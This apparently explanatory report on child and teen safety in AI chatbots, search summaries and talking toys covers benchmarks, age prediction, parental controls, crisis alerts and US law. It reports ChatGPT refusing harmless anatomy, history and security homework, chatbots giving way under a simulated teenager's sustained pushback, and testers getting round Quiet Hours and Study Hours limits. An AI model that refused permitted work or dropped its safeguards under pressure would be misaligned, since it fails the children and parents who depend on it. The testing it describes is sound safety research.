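Common Sense Media (2026) had already given the same rating to Google's AI search features, which many people don't think of as a chatbot. Its assessment, published on 15 July 2026, covered AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, and AI Mode, which answers questions at greater length. The testers made more than 2,600 searches on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15, with Google's SafeSearch filter on.

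Google's answers missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts and sometimes went along with delusions or disordered eating. Some recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had closed permanently in 2023, and a child who reaches a dead line may not try a second number. Every crisis resource ChatGPT named was current.

The two products handled homework similarly. AI Mode completed all 180 assignments the testers gave it. More than four in ten history questions got a substantially different answer from one search to the next. More than a quarter of the citations led to forums and social media posts, which Google displayed with the same authority as research.

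The biggest difference between ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google Search is that parents can, at least in principle, keep a child off ChatGPT, but neither parents nor schools can turn off the search answers. Google lets parents turn off Gemini, so it could evidently offer a similar switch for Search. AI search summaries also reach far more American children than any one chatbot. Common Sense Media gives extra weight to features that families can't avoid, which is partly why a search summary can get the same rating as a chatbot that holds hours-long conversations.

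The shared rating does not show that the two are equally dangerous. The testers used different prompts and ages, and the Google announcement gives no percentage for missed crises to compare with ChatGPT's. A search is also usually shorter than a chatbot conversation, which leaves less time for the answers to drift or a child to become attached.

### How automated benchmarks work

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method of scoring the answers. Researchers can run it on a dozen models in the same week, which avoids the problem of a product changing between rounds of tests. But they usually send the prompts directly to the model through the developer interface, bypassing the app, so the results can't show whether an alert arrives or whether a teenager can skip the tutoring.

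| Benchmark | Imagined user | Where the prompts come from | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinorBench | A child | Written by hand | Share of requests refused |
| Safe-Child-LLM | Ages 7–12 and 13–17 | Existing tests of models for adults | Quality of the response, from 0 to 5 |
| CAREBench | A minor, or someone trying to exploit one | Written by AI, with specialists checking some | Share of unacceptable answers |
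| KIDBench | Ages 7–11 | Rewritten from questions that adults had discussed online | Six qualities, each from 1 to 5 |
| SAFE-Teen | Ages 13–17 | Cases written by clinicians | Share of safety criteria failed |

Early benchmarks mostly counted refusals. *MinorBench* (2025) tested six models with 299 unsuitable requests under four sets of hidden instructions. GPT-4o-mini refused 4 percent of the requests under one set and 97 percent under another. The six models and their scores are now out of date, but it is still true that instructions can matter more than the choice of model, and every teen mode relies on this.

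A test that only counts refusals scores a curt "I can't help with that" as a success. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) argued that a vague refusal may lead a child to keep asking, whereas a clear warning with advice to see an adult might stop the child. It therefore graded responses on a scale from 0 to 5. But its 200 prompts came from collections that researchers had made to attack chatbots for adults, and few children write the way professionals do when they try to break a model.

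Researchers have tried harder to make the prompts in newer benchmarks realistic. For KIDBench, Arif and colleagues started from online discussions in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described what children ask, and rewrote the questions in a child's language. Another AI model then scored each answer on six qualities, including whether a child could understand it, whether it was kind, and whether it set suitable limits. Models did much better on this benchmark when they were given the user's age.

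KIDBench also shows that counting how often a chatbot recommends a trusted adult can mislead, because the chatbot may send a child to the person causing harm. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm. About a quarter sent the child to a parent or family member without qualification, and only 31 percent clearly recommended an adult outside the situation. The rise from 87 to 94 percent in Common Sense Media's test is therefore an improvement only if the adults ChatGPT recommends are safe for the child to approach.

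### Who decides that an answer is safe

People often disagree about what is safe for a child. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, had a panel of 30 parents judge models' answers, and then asked a second parent to judge some of them again. The two parents agreed 78 percent of the time. Part of that was luck, since two people who each call most answers acceptable will often agree without thinking alike. A statistic called kappa removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

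kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.525, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since the observed agreement was 78 percent, chance alone would have produced agreement about 54 percent of the time. A difference of a few points between two chatbots may therefore reflect which parents did the judging.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues used three AI models, adjusted to match human judgements, to judge answers to the full benchmark of 500 prompts. The seven models they tested gave unacceptable answers to between 2 and 58 percent of the prompts. These totals are a limited guide for parents, because eight of the twelve categories concern people who want to use AI against children, for example to groom or blackmail them. A model could improve its score by refusing such requests without becoming better at talking to a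 lonely 12-year-old. The benchmark also doesn't penalise a model for refusing harmless questions.

### Simulated teenagers who push back

Tests that use single questions miss problems that develop over a conversation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models on both single questions and conversations, and found that the best model on single questions was not the best in conversations. The model that did best in conversations still did badly in six of ten in which the user put pressure on it through the relationship, much as a friend might.

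*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of such conversations. Twelve clinicians helped design it, and its scenarios describe a teenager's situation, the support available and what a safe chatbot should notice. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot offered help or refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued it in different ways, with the teenager accepting the answer in one copy and arguing in another. Any later difference between the copies was therefore much more likely to come from her reaction than from the scenario.

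Researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, with and without telling them that the user was aged 13 to 17 and needed extra care. These instructions, based on OpenAI's published principles for minors, cut the failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 percent. The count is strict, because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. Every chatbot improved with the instructions, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest failure rate, at 7.5 percent. This suggests that any current chatbot would struggle to meet a standard as high as Common Sense Media's 95 percent, although the two tests measure different things.

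The instructions worked best on behaviour they expressly ruled out, such as the model calling itself a friend. Failures to discourage emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 percent, although most of the improved answers met the standard only partly. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk, which are harder to address with instructions, stayed at 52 percent.

This seems to conflict with Common Sense Media's finding that ChatGPT was as friendly after the launch as before, but the difference may lie in what the two tests compared. Mock and colleagues compared models with and without instructions about teenagers, while ChatGPT's teen accounts already had safeguards before August. Introducing safeguards may bring most of the benefit, and revising them may add little.

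Several chatbots kept to their limits less reliably when the simulated teenager kept pushing back. Without the instructions, this pressure raised failures on mental-health diagnosis, medication advice and substance misuse by about 10 to 12 percentage points. With the instructions, failures rose by only 4 points for substance misuse but still by about 10 for diagnosis. Testers found the same weakness in talking toys over long conversations, though teenagers can argue much better than the five-year-olds who might use those toys.

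Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models write before they answer. When the reasoning did not identify a risk, 66 percent of the answers failed. When it identified the risk but did not plan everything the situation called for, 58 percent failed, and when it did both, 14 percent failed. Developers may therefore gain more from teaching a model how to respond to warning signs than from teaching it to spot more of them. However, the recorded reasoning may leave out part of what influenced the answer, and risks that are harder to identify may also be harder to handle.

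An AI model also scored all these conversations. In a check of 30 conversations, its verdicts matched those of the majority of clinicians 91 percent of the time, but most of those verdicts were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 verdicts about the quality of an answer, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Clinicians mostly found the simulated teenagers realistic, but no real teenagers were asked to check them.

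Companies can also train a model to do well on a published benchmark without making it safer in other conversations. OpenAI has begun to include its own tests for users under 18 in the reports it publishes with new models. These tests would be more convincing if outsiders could run them on the finished product, and if OpenAI published how often real teenagers in crisis are given a hotline number, by subject and month. It already cites such data to dispute Common Sense Media's results.

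## Safeguards: how each works and where it fails

A safeguard can fail by missing a danger, as when a filter lets a talking toy tell a child where to find matches, or by blocking something useful, as when a filter stops a chatbot from explaining the kidneys to a twelve-year-old. Companies can often reduce one kind of failure only by increasing the other, so parents who ask for stronger protection will usually get more false alarms too.

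### Finding out who is a child

A teen mode protects a teenager only if the company knows the user is a teenager. JCOTS divides age assurance, or establishing a user's age, into three methods: asking for a birth date, inferring age from how someone uses a service, and checking a document such as a driving licence. A child can get past the birth-date question by entering an earlier year. A document is much harder to fake, but requiring one makes every adult give up their anonymity to use a chatbot.

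With age prediction, most adults can skip that check. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the software uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how the owner uses it over time and what age the owner gave. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation. An adult wrongly classified as a teenager can leave the teen mode by sending a live selfie or a photograph of an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

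Software like this can be quite accurate and still make a great many mistakes, as an illustrative example shows. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and 10 percent of them belong to minors. Its software catches 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It therefore finds 90,000 minors, misses 10,000, and flags 45,000 adults. Two thirds of the 135,000 flagged accounts belong to minors. In general:

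share of flags that are right = (m × c) / (m × c + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of accounts that belong to minors, c is the share of minors the software catches, and f is the share of adults it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on m. If minors held only 2 percent of a service's accounts, nearly three in four of the accounts flagged by the same software would belong to adults.

The software scores each account, and the company sets the minimum score for switching an account to the teen mode. The table shows what happens when the company moves that threshold, using illustrative rates throughout.

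| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | 30,000 | 9,000 | 89% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| Low | 97% | 15% | 3,000 | 135,000 | 42% |

The low threshold misclassifies the most users, but it may still be the best choice. An adult placed in the teen mode loses some features until she proves her age, while a 13-year-old whom the software misses may use the adult version for years. OpenAI similarly promises to default to the safer version when it is unsure. But Common Sense Media's testers stayed in the adult version for a week after saying they were 13, so the rule evidently doesn't cover every doubtful account.

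The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* notes that OpenAI has not published the system's accuracy, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table it most resembles. People who use ChatGPT without logging in leave no account history to examine. At the launch, Torney and Radesky asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who use it this way.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen mode and felt that proving their age would invade their privacy. A woman who asks ChatGPT how to leave a violent husband has good reason not to want her passport linked to her account. OpenAI reduces this risk by having Persona delete the picture within seven days, never receiving the picture itself, and generally letting adults moved by age prediction keep using the teen mode if they refuse the check. But OpenAI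 does receive a date of birth or an estimated age. Persona could instead confirm only that an adult is over 18, which is all OpenAI needs to choose a mode.

Estimating age from a face involves the same trade-off. NIST, the American standards agency, found in 2014 that the best software came within five years of a person's age 67 percent of the time. The software has improved a lot since. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports a false positive rate of about 1.7 percent for the best product in a more recent "Challenge 25" test. Under a Challenge 25 rule, anyone who appears younger than 25 has to prove their age another way, so few 17-year-olds get through, but most 20-year-olds have to show a document. A margin like this doesn't help a company separate 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds, because errors of a few years are still common.

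Estimating age from a voice is less reliable. Stewart and colleagues found that every model they tested sometimes judged the speaker in the same recording to be both under 13 and over 18. In one case, other software had corrupted the recordings without any warning, and a model judged children aged 5 to 10 to be in their thirties and forties. It also invented explanations for its answers. The researchers conclude that companies should test the whole system, from the microphone to the age estimate, because testing the model alone would have missed this fault. A toy maker can avoid the problem by asking a parent for the child's age, but a toy set for a 9-year-old won't protect a 4-year-old brother who picks it up.

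*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) describes software that judges whether a speaker is a minor from the conversation alone. It first decides whether there is reason to estimate the speaker's age, then gives its judgement with a confidence score and evidence from the conversation. A reviewer could check that evidence, which is harder to do with a score based on log-in times. But the software has to examine what people say quite closely, and it may judge a mother who pastes in her son's homework to be a minor.

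### Refusing a topic or answering it well

Companies limit topics with hidden instructions, training and filters. Meta based its default setting for teenagers on public guidelines for films suitable from age 13, according to its *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). Parents can choose a stricter setting, Limited Content, in which Meta AI declines a wider range of requests. Parents already understand film ratings, which is an advantage, but nobody can check a chatbot's answers in advance the way a reviewer can watch a whole film before it opens.

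Strict limits also block schoolwork. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, used a ChatGPT account in a child's name and monitored the linked parent's inbox. ChatGPT often refused harmless questions related to sensitive subjects, including anatomy homework, history that quoted slurs, and how to avoid getting hacked. It refused most often when a question contained a suspicious keyword. The parent was not notified of these refusals, so a family would not have known that the limits were too strict.

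An AI model drafted the questions, and the results may not describe ChatGPT now because OpenAI has changed it since. The trade-off remains, though. Ersoz and colleagues recommend answering the useful part of a question and leaving out the harmful part. A pupil who asks how hackers steal passwords can learn to recognise a fake login page without getting the code for one. This is harder than refusing, and a model that does it badly may include the harmful part. A company can reasonably have its chatbot refuse outright where one bad answer could kill someone, and accept more risk on questions about anatomy.

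Answers should also fit the child's age. The hidden instructions can state the age and ask for short sentences, familiar words and one idea at a time. Software can then measure the reading level of each reply and have the model rewrite a difficult one before the child sees it. ChatGPT seems to lack an effective check of this kind, since Common Sense Media found that its answers averaged an eleventh-grade level across the full set of later tests, about three years above the level of a typical 13-year-old. Simplifying may also remove important details, such as an exception in an answer about medicines. Easy words don't make a subject suitable either, since a six-year-old may be able to follow an explanation of a massacre that she shouldn't hear at bedtime.

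### A character that makes no claims on the child

Persona limits bar software from claiming that it has feelings, is the child's friend or needs the child's company. They are meant to prevent the one-sided attachment that critics fear. JCOTS links emotional harm to human-like design, flattery, techniques that prolong conversations and weak ways of ending them, but concedes there is little evidence so far that any of these features causes harm across the population.

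Instructions work best against statements that a company can write down in advance. The Next Web reports that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget the model shouldn't call itself a friend or suggest that it has personal feelings. An implied relationship is harder to rule out. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?" it answered as her partner. That question is romantic only because it implies a relationship, so it contains no romantic word for a filter to find.

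Limits on a chatbot's persona can also make it cold or dull. A child who has just described being bullied may need a gentle answer, and a four-year-old can't play dragons with a toy that keeps explaining that it is a computer. A sensible rule would let the toy pretend to be a hungry dragon during a game but stop it from telling the child that it gets lonely when they go to dinner.

Meta announced a blunter method in a later update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). It would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause covered people who had given a teenager's birthday and people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age prediction suspected of being teenagers. Removing a character is more reliable than correcting it, because it prevents the conversation entirely. However, teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant,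 and those whom the age prediction missed kept access to the characters.

### Ending the session

ChatGPT's break reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat. Common Sense Media's testers saw two reminders, both in chats of more than 150 messages, which take roughly an hour and a half. Testers who sent nearly 400 prompts over three hours, spread across several chats, saw none. A teenager who opens a new chat for every subject could therefore use ChatGPT all afternoon without a reminder. Counting the total minutes an account is used each day would close this gap.

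A teenager can leave Study Hours, which are flexible by design, by deleting the "@study" that the app puts in front of each message. Quiet Hours, during which a parent makes ChatGPT unavailable, are a firmer limit, but the testers got around them by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI could fix this by storing the parent's time zone on its own servers.

A strict time limit can be dangerous if it cuts off a teenager who is describing a crisis. Clinicians reviewed Meta AI's answers about suicide and self-harm, and Meta is using their comments to keep the assistant from ending such conversations too abruptly. A time limit should therefore let a conversation about a crisis continue long enough for the chatbot to give a helpline number and urge the teenager to contact a particular adult.

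A toy should end a conversation without pressing the child to stay. The maker can replace the language model's farewell with a recorded line, such as "Bye, have fun!", and then have the microphone switch off. The software still has to detect that the child wants to stop, and a three-year-old may walk away without saying anything. The toy should therefore also end the session when the child goes silent, without calling the child back.

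### What parents can see and change

A parent who links their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can manage eleven settings. By default, OpenAI turns on the sensitive-content filter, but also voice mode, image generation, memory and the use of conversations to improve its models. Quiet Hours and Study Hours are off until someone schedules them. A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing therefore gets the filter and alerts but no time limits, which falls short of age-appropriate design.

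Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their ChatGPT accounts at any time, as Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) pointed out when the controls first appeared. If the teenager does so, OpenAI notifies the parent, but the parent's settings and alerts stop working. This option is useful for a 17-year-old with a controlling father, but a 13-year-old has it too.

Many parents never turn on parental controls. FOSI's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* reports that only about half of US parents use them on tablets, and fewer on phones, laptops and game consoles. Meta says the number of American teenagers under its supervision tools more than doubled in a year, but doesn't give the figure. For a large share of children, protections that work without a parent therefore matter more than parental controls.

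Companies must also decide how much of a conversation a parent should see. On 5 October 2026 Meta extended supervision to its separate Meta AI app. Parents will see the topics a teenager has discussed in the past seven days, "but not the conversations themselves", according to the company (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Meta had introduced the same arrangement in Instagram, Facebook and Messenger in April. A parent can open a topic such as Health and Wellbeing to see categories such as fitness or mental health. A topic appears even if Meta AI refused to answer. The list shows at most ten topics, and teenagers can see it too, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*.

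Showing parents the topics of a teenager's chats, rather than the full text, is a reasonable compromise. A girl who knows that her mother can read every word will probably stop asking ChatGPT or Meta AI about her body and ask somewhere her mother can't look. She sees the same list of topics as her mother, so the supervision isn't secret. But a label can make a parent worry too much or too little. "Mental health" could mean an essay on anxiety or a confession, and a parent who assumes the worst may start the interrogation that Meta wanted to avoid. Meta offers parents conversation starters, written with the Cyberbullying Research Center, to encourage calmer questions.

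How much parents should see depends on the child's age. A five-year-old needs little privacy from her parents, and somebody needs to know what her toy has been saying, so full transcripts make sense for a toy if the company deletes them quickly. A 16-year-old has a much stronger claim to privacy. FOSI found that 89 percent of children feel comfortable telling a parent when something online makes them feel unsafe, which suggests that families could rely more on conversation than on surveillance. But many children who get something unsuitable from a chatbot don't tell an adult.

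### Parental alerts and human review

Alerts to parents are an exception to a teenager's privacy, reserved for serious danger. On ChatGPT, software looks for signs that a teenager may harm themselves, and a small team of trained reviewers at OpenAI checks what it flags before anyone contacts a parent. Jonas says these reviewers are full-time employees and that OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour.

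Meta introduced parental alerts for teenagers' conversations with Meta AI in July 2026. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a dedicated AI system looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and people review every chat it flags. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent.

Even a small error rate produces many false alerts when few teenagers are in crisis. Suppose 10,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 100 of them are in crisis. If the software catches 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,900, or 99 teenagers, parents will receive 179 alerts, of which 80, or about 45 percent, will be right.

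The next table moves the threshold, again with invented rates.

| Threshold | In crisis and caught | In crisis and missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 20 | 75% |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 99 | 45% |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low identifies 15 more teenagers in crisis but adds 396 false alerts, about 26 for each additional teenager identified. Many parents would accept that trade-off, since a false alert usually means a frightening evening and a missed crisis can mean a death. But false alerts also do lasting harm. A parent who has had three false alerts may ignore the next alert, and a teenager whose dark joke led to a family row may stop confiding in anyone.

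Human reviewers improve these numbers. Suppose they dismiss 80 percent of the false flags and, by mistake, 5 percent of the real ones. With the low threshold, parents would then get about 189 alerts, 48 percent of them correct, and about 10 teenagers in crisis would go unnoticed. The middle threshold without review misses twice as many, with a similar share of correct alerts. But strangers would read 590 teenagers' conversations, and each review would delay the alert. Reviewers also can't help a teenager whom the software never flagged.

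Meta sends parents a related alert when a teenager repeatedly searches Instagram for suicide or self-harm. *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta extended these alerts to Facebook on 29 October. CBS News quotes the company as requiring "a few searches within a short period of time" while still leaning towards caution, but Meta didn't give the number. Requiring several searches avoids alerts about a pupil who looks up one word for an essay, but it also misses a teenager who is seriously considering suicide or self-harm and searches only once.

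Alerts cover only some dangers. In Ersoz and colleagues' tests, physical harm, pornography and some health questions occasionally triggered an alert, while fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations never did. The researchers suggest adding categories that parents could choose from. Some choice would be sensible, because every extra category adds false alerts and few parents need to know about malware as urgently as about self-harm.

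OpenAI's alerts give parents the type of concern and some advice, but no transcript. The alerts that Common Sense Media received didn't include the time of the conversation, and no further alerts came when conversations about the same dangers continued. A parent who reads such an alert can't tell whether their child wrote about suicide last night or a minute ago. Adding the time would help parents a great deal and reveal almost nothing about what the child wrote.

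### Handing over to an adult

In a real emergency, a chatbot has to bring in a person who can help. The simplest way is to tell the child whom to contact. Common Sense Media reports that some AI mental-health apps built for teenagers phone a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. Meta is building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals worldwide in the year before its July announcement. Contacting emergency services can save someone whose parents are asleep or absent, but a mistake may send police to a family where nothing is wrong.

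A parent may also be the source of the danger. Common Sense Media's invented users included Amara, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, who wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." No alert went out in that test. An alert to the father of a real girl in Amara's position could make things much worse, so even a system that reliably notified every linked parent would not protect her.

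OpenAI lets a teenager link to only one parent or guardian, and its instructions don't explain what reviewers do when a teenager is afraid of that person. Reviewers could withhold the alert and refer the case to a child-protection service instead. Teenagers could also name a second adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. OpenAI already offers adults a similar feature, Trusted Contact, which notifies a person they have chosen if the company finds a serious concern about suicide. A teenager might choose badly, so the company would need to check that the contact is an adult who has agreed to help.

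Teenagers should know about the handover before they need it. ChatGPT told one tester that it wouldn't contact her parents, even though she was using a linked account with alerts turned on. This may be literally true, since OpenAI's staff decide whether to send an alert, but a 16-year-old would take it as a promise of secrecy. School counsellors usually explain at the start that they can't keep a secret if someone is in danger. Some teenagers will say less after hearing this, which is a drawback. But a teenager who expected secrecy and later found out that their parents had been alerted would probably not ask for help again.

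### Keeping and using less data

Children can't easily judge what information they are giving away. Keeping data to a minimum means collecting only what the product needs, deleting it soon, and not using it for advertising or to train models. OpenAI can use a teenager's ChatGPT conversations to train its models unless the teenager or a linked parent turns this off. Common Sense Media adds that deleting a conversation affects only future training and doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

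OpenAI promises on its help page not to show advertisements on accounts in the teen mode. Common Sense Media found no such commitment in the company's legal documents. Its testers' free accounts for 13-year-olds showed no advertisements, but ChatGPT often recommended products with photographs, prices and links to buy them, which a parent may not see as much different from advertising. Another safeguard, refusing to train on children's conversations, means that models learn less about how children talk, which is one reason speech recognition works so poorly for children. Companies can instead pay for recordings made with parents' informed consent.

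Age prediction and alerts both need data, so they conflict with limits on what a company keeps. Deleting data can also be harmful. When a tester who had described hearing voices wrote that it was all a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it, ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory, though it recommended speaking to an adult. A company can reduce the conflict by storing flagged exchanges for a few weeks in a separate system that reviewers can read but the advertising and training teams can't.

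### An adult product with filters or one built for children

Torney and Radesky contrast ChatGPT's teen mode with YouTube Kids, which is a separate app. With a mode, teenagers get a capable model that a large company maintains, and they don't have to install an app they may think is for babies. But the model still has everything it learned about drugs and sex, and the filters have to work in every conversation. New features can also reach minors before anyone has considered minors as users. OpenAI's default settings let a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's use a cloud browser and run code that connects to the internet.

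A product built for children can be limited to content chosen for them. A speaker that plays 200 recorded stories will never explain how to strike a match, so it needs no filter for that, but it also can't answer a question about volcanoes. Many talking toys are only partly built for children. They put a children's character on a model made for adults, and the company that has to fix their faults is often much smaller than the model's developer.

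No experiment has compared the two approaches with the same children, but the case for leaving subjects out is stronger for younger children. A four-year-old may not notice that a chatbot can discuss only 50 subjects, while a 16-year-old loses a lot.

The four kinds of product therefore need different safeguards.

| Product | Who talks to the software | Safeguards that matter most | Safeguards that add little |
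|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot used by a parent | An adult | Clear statements of doubt, referral to a doctor, control over stored details about the child | Parental alerts, limits on reading level |
| Parent-operated story app | An adult | A PIN, a preview of words and pictures, quick deletion of photographs | Age prediction, crisis alerts |
| General-purpose chatbot with a teen mode | A teenager, often alone | Age prediction, persona limits, alerts with human review, helpline numbers | A parent's preview of answers |
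| Talking toy or other child-facing product | A small child | Push-to-talk, few subjects, a recorded goodbye, short storage | Age prediction, written warnings |

In a story app, the parent filters the content. A father who reads the story first can remove a wolf that he knows would frighten his daughter. The company mainly has to make the preview easy, protect the photographs and keep the child from using the app alone. Crisis alerts would be pointless because they would go to the parent, who is already the person typing.

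A toy has to work safely without an adult nearby for at least part of the afternoon. Its maker can't rely on the age setting when siblings share the toy, so the toy should suit the youngest age on the label. An alert is a weak substitute for an adult nearby, especially since it depends on a transcript of a small child's speech, which may contain errors. The best protections for a toy are physical or fixed in advance, such as a button the child has to hold down and a short list of topics the toy can discuss.

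## What laws, standards and lawsuits require

Companies adopted most of these safeguards voluntarily and can drop them unless a law requires them. US federal law mainly protects young children's data rather than regulating what chatbots tell them. Several states have begun to regulate chatbot conversations, but the most detailed state rules don't apply until July 2027.

### Children's data, and what a parent types in

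The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 covers commercial apps, websites and connected toys aimed at children under 13, and any other online service whose operator actually knows it is collecting personal information from a child that young. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that these companies must notify parents directly, post a notice online, and get "verifiable" consent. In practice, this means using a method likely to reach an adult, such as a card payment or an identity check.

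COPPA clearly covers a talking toy for five-year-olds. It usually does not cover a ten-year-old's use of ChatGPT if the child signed up with a false birth year, because the law would apply only if OpenAI knew the child's age. It is less clear whether a company "knows" a child's age once the child has mentioned it to the chatbot.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, has since tightened its rule, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with nearly all of the changes. Two of them matter for talking toys. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule*, companies can no longer keep children's data indefinitely, and they need separate consent before disclosing it to third parties. The FTC makes an exception for disclosures that the service can't work without, which would probably cover a toy maker sending a child's question to an AI model it rents from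 another company. The exception does not cover disclosures for training AI, which need their own consent.

Recordings of a child's voice already counted as personal information. BBB National Programs' *Reminder* explains that the amended rule adds voiceprints, which are measurements that can identify a speaker. The FTC had proposed covering all data derived from a voice, but Mondaq reports that the agency dropped the broader wording. A transcript stored under a child's account is still personal information, because the account identifies the child. A company may skip parental consent if it uses a recording only to answer the child's request, collects nothing else and deletes the recording immediately. Few makers of conversational toys could use this exception, since most keep transcripts or a profile.

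The rule sets no maximum storage period. Curio's 90 days for transcripts and Miko's three years for face scans could both be lawful if each company needs the data for that long, though three years is much harder to justify.

COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, mostly doesn't cover products that parents operate, because it applies to information a company collects from a child, not information an adult supplies about a child. A toy maker needs a parent's consent if a six-year-old tells the toy her name and school, but COPPA doesn't protect those details, or her photograph, if her father gives them to a story app. State privacy laws may still apply, and the father at least chose to share the information, but he may not know that COPPA doesn't cover the app.

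### What the FTC has done

In the FTC's best-known case about children's voices, the US government accused Amazon in May 2023 of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, and of keeping transcripts even after parents had asked it to delete their child's data. Amazon had used the recordings to improve Alexa's speech recognition. It denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million and to delete children's inactive accounts, certain recordings and location data. Because Amazon settled, no court decided whether the accusations were true. The settlement still shows what the FTC thinks COPPA requires, and other companies' lawyers read it that way.

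In September 2025 the FTC accused Apitor, which makes programmable toy robots, of letting a Chinese company collect children's locations through its app without parents' consent. Apitor settled too. Both cases were about data, and COPPA gives the FTC no power over a toy that tells a child where to find matches. However, the agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in general.

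Later that month the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, names the seven companies ordered to respond: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked them, among other things, how they enforce age limits and what they do with personal information from conversations. The inquiry was a study, so an order did not mean that the FTC suspected a company of breaking the law.

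DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, warned that such studies usually end in a staff report and often take years. The report was still forthcoming in June 2026, and California had already acted without it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the report could give lawmakers evidence in a debate that had relied on anecdotes and a few prominent cases. Unlike outside testers, the FTC can order companies to hand over internal data, so its report could show how often children have worrying conversations.

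### California's two chatbot laws

On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like answers, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for responding to talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

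Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same day. It would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He argued that this could amount to banning minors from using chatbots at all. His reading was fair, because no company can promise that a language model is incapable of giving a harmful answer.

Common Sense Media, which had backed the vetoed bill, then proposed a California ballot measure with its own rules. OpenAI drafted a competing measure. In January 2026 the two merged their proposals, but the Legislature took up the subject instead. By April the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies were describing the ballot proposals as no longer active. CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the new bill unless lawmakers amended it, but called it "an important step in the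 right direction".

Common Sense Media tests chatbots, campaigns for laws about them and has written proposed rules with OpenAI, whose products it rates. The partnership evidently did not lead to a good rating for OpenAI later that year. But a group that has argued for a particular safeguard has a reason to look for products that lack it, so the counts from its tests deserve more weight than its overall verdicts.

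Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, after the Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that the law is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions, because its definition depends on what the software can do.

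Operators must either establish each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, they will mostly rely on the age bracket that the phone's operating system gives them. On the web they will need another method, and the state's proposed regulations would not allow them to rely on a birth date that users type in.

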